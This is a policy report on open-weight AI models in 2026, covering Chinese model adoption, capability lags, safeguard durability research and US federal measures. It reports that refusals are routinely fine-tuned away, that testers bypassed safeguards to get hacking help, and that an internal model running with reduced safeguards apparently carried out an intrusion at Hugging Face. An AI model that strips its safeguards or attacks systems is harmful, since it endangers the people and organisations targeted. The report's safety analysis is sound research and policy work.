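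The price gap dates back to at least January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from that month that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. Since then, cheap models have become able to do a wider range of work. According to Interconnects, costs fall steeply once an open model with a permissive licence can handle a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company that wants to spend less therefore has a reason to use both kinds of model.

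### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, began their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced on 31 July that the inquiry was continuing, and the chairmen wrote to DoorDash at about the same time. They published their report on 20 November. All three companies told the chairmen that they choose models on performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open models compete well on each.

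Airbnb used Qwen in the customer service agent it launched in 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered limited flexibility, while it could adapt open ones however it liked. It also said that its AI ran overwhelmingly on models of American origin and that it used Chinese ones only through approved American hosts (Outlook India, July, *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). This arrangement means customers' messages never have to reach Alibaba.

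DoorDash built an internal code review system that sends harder problems to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash said that this worked better than its previous system and cost less. It told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

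In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, which it described as comparable to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed only later that it had built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b, the best-known American open model at the time, scored 141. That gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an American company looking for a base model had good reason to choose Kimi K2.5.

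Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, also develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped train. If Cursor drops Kimi, Grok is a more likely replacement than an American open-weight model.

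The three cases explain why companies choose Chinese models but not how many do, because the committees chose companies already known to use them. The companies also had a reason to play down their dependence, since the evidence comes from their own statements and from briefings they gave to legislators who clearly disapproved. But the costs they describe fit AISI's measurements.

The chairmen concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the "price and performance the market demands". That was a fair description of the choice Airbnb and Anysphere had faced, but less so by the time the chairmen published it, because Nvidia, Reflection AI and Meta had all released large open models in the previous six months. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Nobody yet has good figures on whether American companies are switching to these models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers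 urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* noted that the committees found it hard to track how widely Chinese models are used.

### The direction since 2025

Open models have not steadily caught up with closed ones overall. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023. Its estimate for the first five months of 2026 was four months. In hacking, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Its July 2026 estimate showed a shorter lag, though Epoch AI's October figure suggests that some of that improvement had already been lost.

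Comparing raw scores from different months can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives K2.6's successor, K3.1 Pro, only 47 in November, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do poorly, and not because Moonshot's models had got worse.

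Predictions that the lag would disappear have been inaccurate. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its date on how quickly open models had matched earlier closed ones. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, compared with 175 days for Ergo at release. Chinese models took the lead in December 2024, according to Lambert and Brand, and kept it. But Ergo scores higher on Raschka's scale than Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched less than five months earlier. Closed models had reached K3's score in the spring, 95 days before its weights came out, but did not reach Ergo's until June. An American open model with Ergo's December score would have led the world's open models in the summer of 2026.

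Smaller American and Chinese models are even closer in capability. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index in November, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, although the Alibaba model had come out several months earlier.

Chinese developers also face new obstacles. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it was short of chips. American companies have also made their models harder to distil. The magazine expected these two pressures to increase the lag to as much as nine months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release is some evidence against this guess.

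China's lead in open models also depends on its companies continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through a paid interface, and Outlook India reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, even while people in Washington talked about China catching up. China leads in open models because American companies keep their strongest models closed. If Chinese companies did the same, the United States could take the lead in open models without improving its own.

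## The safety dispute over releasing weights

Companies published much stronger open-weight models in 2026 than any that existed when the White House wrote the Action Plan, and the argument over whether this is safe intensified. The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggested. Nvidia, Microsoft and other supporters of open models accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and Anthropic, the best-known critic of open releases, opposes a ban. They disagree about whether a release helps attackers or defenders more, and about how much testing should come first. The technical evidence weakens the case for openness, because researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably survives once someone else has the weights.

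### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the faulty copies would have stayed in use.

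Besides watching for misuse and closing accounts, a company that sells access to a model usually filters questions and answers. The filters are separate software on the company's servers, so anyone running the model elsewhere can leave them out. Users can also fine-tune away a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have done so with thousands of open text models. They report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

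Some of the danger is accidental. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. When many products depend on the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it, and a fix reaches only the companies that choose to install it. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so it is partly a Chinese open-model company's own account of the risks.

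A model's size offers some protection, as Tse and colleagues also note. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which keeps casual attackers away but does little to stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) thought refusal rates were a poor measure of this risk, because a determined attacker would alter the model first.

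OpenAI's researchers altered gpt-oss-120b and tested the results. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. One altered version almost never refused a request. Others were trained further to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but it left this out of the tests because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

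The comparison models were three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

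The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

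Extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability, and no version scored higher than o3. No model, including o3, completed any of OpenAI's simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. They wrote that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

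In its study, OpenAI did not alter the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But a real attacker might have done better than OpenAI, which used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not try retraining the model on the biological documents it had left out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so they could not show whether a novice with gpt-oss would get further in a real laboratory.

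Wallace and colleagues themselves raised a more basic problem. If every developer compares its new model with the best open model available and finds only a small increase in risk, each release looks acceptable, but after ten of them the best open model could be dangerous. They therefore recommended judging absolute risk as well as the marginal, or added, risk on which NTIA had based its 2024 report.

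### Whether stronger models change the picture

The finding about hacking now looks outdated. In AISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 got a little over a third of the way through a simulated corporate network before it stalled. AISI's network is different from OpenAI's, so the results are not directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume that open models can't do this kind of hacking.

AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, AISI did not try to bring out the models' full ability, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Kimi K3, a much larger model, still trailed the leading American closed models in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI.

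AISI treats the lag much as NTIA did in 2024, as time to prepare before attackers have similar models without the safeguards, though this helps only if defenders use the time.

The evidence on biology is less clear. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology when it released gpt-oss. If the usual lag of a few months also applies to biology, open models would have reached a similar level around the start of 2026. That estimate is extrapolated from other subjects, but OpenAI's 2025 result does not rule it out.

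### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after an outsider trains the model further. Much of this work adds a defence to a finished model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) applied six such defences to four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and attacked each combination at three settings, for a total of 72 runs. Developers had usually tested these defences against attacks of a fixed length, so the study ran its attacks for longer.

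All 72 models ended more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the strongest setting, the defended versions of one model ended within 0.013 of the undefended version. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to finish their work before release, while attackers can decide afterwards how long to continue.

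A more promising approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, reported that this could be more than ten times as resistant as defences added later. The institute worked on the experiment with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and the University of Oxford.

Filtering that makes a model ten times as resistant can still be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that undoing the filtering in that experiment, on a model with 6.9 billion weights, would cost less than $100 in computing. That figure assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model, and many attackers would not meet both conditions.

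Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, then tested filtering on models that process protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and the models are small enough for many people to run. The team trained versions with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering initially worked as intended. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The smallest models recovered the lost ability almost immediately. Recovery took longer for larger models, but even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

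OpenAI had less success with a mild version of filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on how a developer filters. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Such broad removal is a problem for hacking, because finding a weakness takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it.

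Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at one subject while the models learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text a model needed to match one trained on medical text all along.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, plus unlearning after training | Filtering, plus suppression during training |
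| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, with little damage to general ability, and the advantage grew with model size. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, which is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, or roughly a hundredth of one per cent of the model's training data. The models were also tiny. Kimi K3 has more than 2,700 times as many weights as the largest of them. The method is best seen as a promising direction.

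Another design keeps dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model so that a developer can leave it out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained it to store what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one specialised programming language in separate modules. Removing a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject. In an early test on children's stories, the model kept 95% of the wanted abilities by their measure, compared with 96% for separate models trained on filtered data. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

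A company could use this technique to train a single model, publish it without the virology module, and keep that module for vetted laboratories. The removed abilities were about as hard to recover as they are after filtering, but Roland and colleagues tested this only against an attacker with about half a million tokens of data. They expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability.

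AISI wrote in 2025 that no current method offers a hard guarantee, and it listed withholding the weights of high-risk models as one option. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a problem that needs work. These results show that developers should assume, for now, that a skilled attacker can undo any safeguard they build in, but not that a lasting safeguard is impossible.

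### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, alarmed Silicon Valley in July 2026. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter in which they also asked for wider access to computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The first signers included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and a later copy of the letter lists about 270 names, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash.

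The signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue that openness can improve security, for two main reasons. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. And if the world relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure that someone could breach or misuse without outsiders noticing.

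The break-in at Hugging Face that same month is the best evidence for the first argument. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the company's security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried leading closed models through their paid interfaces, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

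The attacker in that case was a closed model. OpenAI identified the main cause as an unreleased internal model running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking ability. This also supports the signers' second argument, since keeping the weights secret did not prevent the intrusion. But this is one case, and Commey points out that nobody has measured how often closed models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get an exception. A vetted team could also get the same help from a closed model if the developer offered an emergency mode.

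The signers' comparison with open-source software is weaker. A volunteer can fix a flaw in an open-source program, and users normally install the update. Nobody can patch a language model as neatly, and an attacker can keep using the old weights. Outside scrutiny helps researchers find problems in open models, but it helps less with repairing copies already in circulation.

Like Nvidia and Microsoft, most of the signers have money at stake in open models.

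### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios. Some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Google and OpenAI had signed by then, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company outside the campaign.

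Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks it does not matter whether such a government releases its models, because the most dangerous one might be kept secret for its army and security services. His second fear is misuse by individuals or groups. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

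He asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling.
- It should act against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through compulsory safety tests before release.

Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He rejected their claim that openness necessarily favours defenders, and thought it no less likely to favour attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from materials that are easy to buy, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute.

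The signers also want rigorous evaluation, but they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release. Testing first makes more sense for a model that nobody can recall, because by the time harm is demonstrated, the people causing it already have the weights. The signers reasonably fear that tests will grow into barriers for small developers, which is why Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

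The weak point in his proposal is that the tests would have to be global, as he acknowledged, and China would have to take part. He thinks this might be possible for biological weapons, because China does not want them either. The framework that Z.ai helped write is voluntary, but it offers a little evidence for his optimism because it recommends stricter warning levels for open models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model needs a larger margin of safety before release, because a closed model's developer can still respond after release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

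Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells only closed models. But that interest does not easily explain why it opposed a ban on Chinese models, since the ban would have hurt some of its cheapest competitors.

### AISI and the international reports

AISI, which has no products to sell, takes a position between the two. It says open models have real benefits, such as allowing research that requires access to weights, some of which AISI does itself. It also says that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It thinks two of the most important precautions are selecting training data carefully and auditing models with full access to the weights, including trying to make them as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did an audit of this kind on its own model, gpt-oss.

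The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, describes filtering training data as a promising way to make open models more resistant to tampering. It also warns that filtering is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. Tse and colleagues cite the same report for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Whether to release weights therefore depends on a judgement about each model, which is roughly what AISI also recommends.

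### A model of who has to wait

The disagreement over attackers and defenders is partly about timing, and Commey's paper puts it into mathematics. A developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. An imaginary planner, who cares about society as a whole, chooses among four policies:

- keep the model closed and control access
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
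- publish it now with safeguards
- publish it now with few safeguards

The decision to release or withhold a model affects three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might steal or distil one, or download a foreign competitor's model. Commey assumes that each of these two groups finds a substitute independently, at a random time and at a constant average rate per year, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. In the basic version, everyone can immediately use a published model, and sophisticated attackers can remove its safeguards.

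The planner gives each policy a score, W, for its total effect on society:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

b(t) is the benefit per year at time t, from things like privacy, competition and local control. H(t) is the expected harm per year, which includes opportunistic misuse and rises as attackers gain abilities relative to defenders. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later years at rate ρ. I is a one-time penalty for lasting losses, such as those that arise because nobody can recall published weights. The planner picks the policy with the highest W.

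Withholding gives each group a certain amount of access over time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ, its expected access, measured in discounted years, is:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

This rises with λ, so withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate of 0.35. For attackers, A = 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09.

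| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted years of access if the developer withholds the model | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access if it publishes now | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Gain from publication | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Both groups gain from publication, but defenders gain more because they would have waited longer without it. The result reverses if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Publication then adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected abilities after one year as to the defenders'.

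Even with the figures in the table, the best policy in Commey's full calculation is to give selected defenders the model for about 1.7 years before publishing it, which scores −1.07. Publishing now with safeguards scores −1.11, keeping the model closed −1.46 and publishing with few safeguards −1.96. The top two scores are close, and 1.7 years is near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so neither the ranking of those two policies nor the length of the delay should guide a real decision.

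Defenders also have to act quickly enough to benefit from the head start. If selected defenders take about five months on average to put protections in place, a six-month head start gives them roughly a 60% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or the model becomes public. If defenders take two years and attackers need only three months to find a substitute, even an unlimited head start gives defenders just a one-in-nine chance of finishing first.

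A critic who shares Amodei's position could object that the comparison considers the wrong attackers. States will find a substitute anyway, but a lone person who wants to make a virus would depend almost entirely on published weights for a capable model. One successful attack could do far more harm than years of better defence would prevent, and the weights would stay available afterwards. On this view, the rate at which states find substitutes hardly matters.

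Commey replies that the score already covers this, because H includes opportunistic misuse and I is the penalty for irreversible release. Either can be large enough to make withholding the best policy, however quickly states find substitutes. This answers the charge that Commey's model is biased towards release, but its results depend on quantities nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders actually wait and how many people would attempt an attack only if the AI model were free to download. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was the best policy in 44% and keeping the AI model closed was best in 18%. With wider ranges for the assumptions, the shares were 33% and 32%.

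Commey's framework is still useful because its conclusions differ from one danger to another. In hacking, states have their own models, capable open ones are already available, and at least one defender found that closed models refused to help. These facts make the case for publication stronger than it was in 2024. In biology, few individuals have a good substitute, and defences take years to build even when scientists have the best models. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish a model strong at hacking while withholding one equally strong at virology.

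## Federal decisions on open models in 2026

Commey's framework would have a developer weigh each danger separately. In 2026 the Trump administration used a simpler test based on whether a model's weights were public. It put heavy pressure on American companies with strong closed models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its closed models in June. Most of its support for American open models consisted of leaving them alone. By December it had not decided what to do about Chinese open models.

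| Measure | Stage by December 2026 | American closed models | American open models | Chinese open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export-control letter, 12 June | Lifted at the end of June | Anthropic withdrew two models | No effect | No effect |
| Testing framework, 4 August | Agreed but unpublished | Developers asked to submit the strongest | Exempt | Outside it |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies signed | Internal controls and outside audits | Nvidia and Meta signed too | No effect |
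| Disclosure rule | Under discussion | No effect | No effect | American users would have to name them |
| House chairmen's report, 20 November | Advice only | No effect | Help for developers | No place in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure |

### The June order

Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software. He told officials to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

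Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the framework had to let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Because the 30 days come before those partners receive the model, the public could wait much longer than a month. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

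The order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But industry executives had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reports that they thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came up afterwards. The title of the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same point more bluntly.

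### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

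Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and got unrestricted help with hacking. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm.

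Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this, or for treating an AI model as a controlled item.

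The legal dispute turns on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* works through the argument:

- Under Commerce's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology.
- A person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.
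- The government could reply that distillation makes access as good as release.
- But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

That last comparison is strong, though distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubted Commerce already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

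Published weights are much better protected. Commerce's rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which describes a model that anyone can download better than it describes Fable. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also attributes the lenient treatment of open models so far to a practical obstacle, that nobody can contain weights after publication.

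A company that is about to publish is in a weaker position because its software is not yet widely disseminated. If the courts accepted the reasoning in the June letter, Commerce might be able to send a similar letter to the developer of an open model the week before its release. Nobody has reported any plan to do this. Still, the June letter gave Commerce a possible way to stop an open release without a new law, and the Action Plan's promise to leave release decisions to developers was only a statement of policy.

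Meanwhile, access to closed models became less dependable. On the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want it to become normal practice. Chinese developers saw an opportunity, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of them as saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". The restrictions gave foreign companies a stronger reason to choose open weights than anything in the Action Plan, but they did little for American open models because the best free alternatives that month were Chinese.

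### The August testing framework

Officials presented the finished framework on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The White House chose not to publish it, so everything known about its contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model has to be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Ramkumar's sources specified that these abilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured on benchmarks. They expected the guidelines to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX's and Meta's might fall outside them. The officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model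 qualifies.

Developers are supposed to submit models nearly ready for release. The models then stay in high-security facilities, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported limits on employees' access, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the government would be restricting a company's use of its own unreleased model, which earlier proposals for AI rules mostly ignored.

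Open models are exempt, and the White House added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. The exemption would have almost no effect if "closed" described the state of the weights during the review, because every model's weights are private before release, including those of a model that its developer intends to publish. The word far more likely describes the developer's plans, since officials told the companies that open models were exempt. Under that reading, an American open model never needs testing. But Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, or what would follow if they did.

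Being left out of the framework spares developers of open models a month's delay, which helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Some were still unhappy to be left out. Smaller laboratories feared that the framework would favour "government-approved" closed models. A bank or hospital may prefer a closed model that the government has tested to an open one that it has not. The White House keeps secret which models have gone through the process, so any such advantage depends on developers telling their customers.

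The exemption was a setback for Amodei's campaign for compulsory tests. It looks backwards at first because it spares the models that nobody can recall once they are released. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026) defends the decision on the ground that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection.

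A better defence rests on the lag between open and closed models. If the strongest American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones, the government has already had a chance to test closed models of similar ability, so it should have a fair idea of what the open model can do before anyone can download it. NTIA had a similar idea in 2024. The argument fails if an American company publishes an open model at the frontier. It also assumes that the government will act on what it learned from the closed models, and nobody has reported a threshold at which it would.

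At the same meeting, officials told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), citing American news reports, said that a sudden improvement in an open model's abilities could trigger this change.

Including open models in a 30-day review would make American ones lag further behind at release. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. If an American company held back an equally good open model for the review, its lag would be 94 days, almost 50% longer, while Moonshot, which makes Kimi, would not have to wait.

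Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it on 10 September, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, particularly for the exemption. A company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open model needs to know the terms, and a foreign government choosing between American models would like to know them too.

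### Whether Chinese open models are exempt

News reports on 4 August seemed to disagree about whether the testing exemption for open models covered Chinese ones. Ramkumar described an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". Bloomberg reported, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, that the White House had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not face testing either.

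Both reports are consistent with the criterion as Axios and Ramkumar described it. The government asks for closed American models, so a Chinese open model fails the criterion on both counts. The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that", and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

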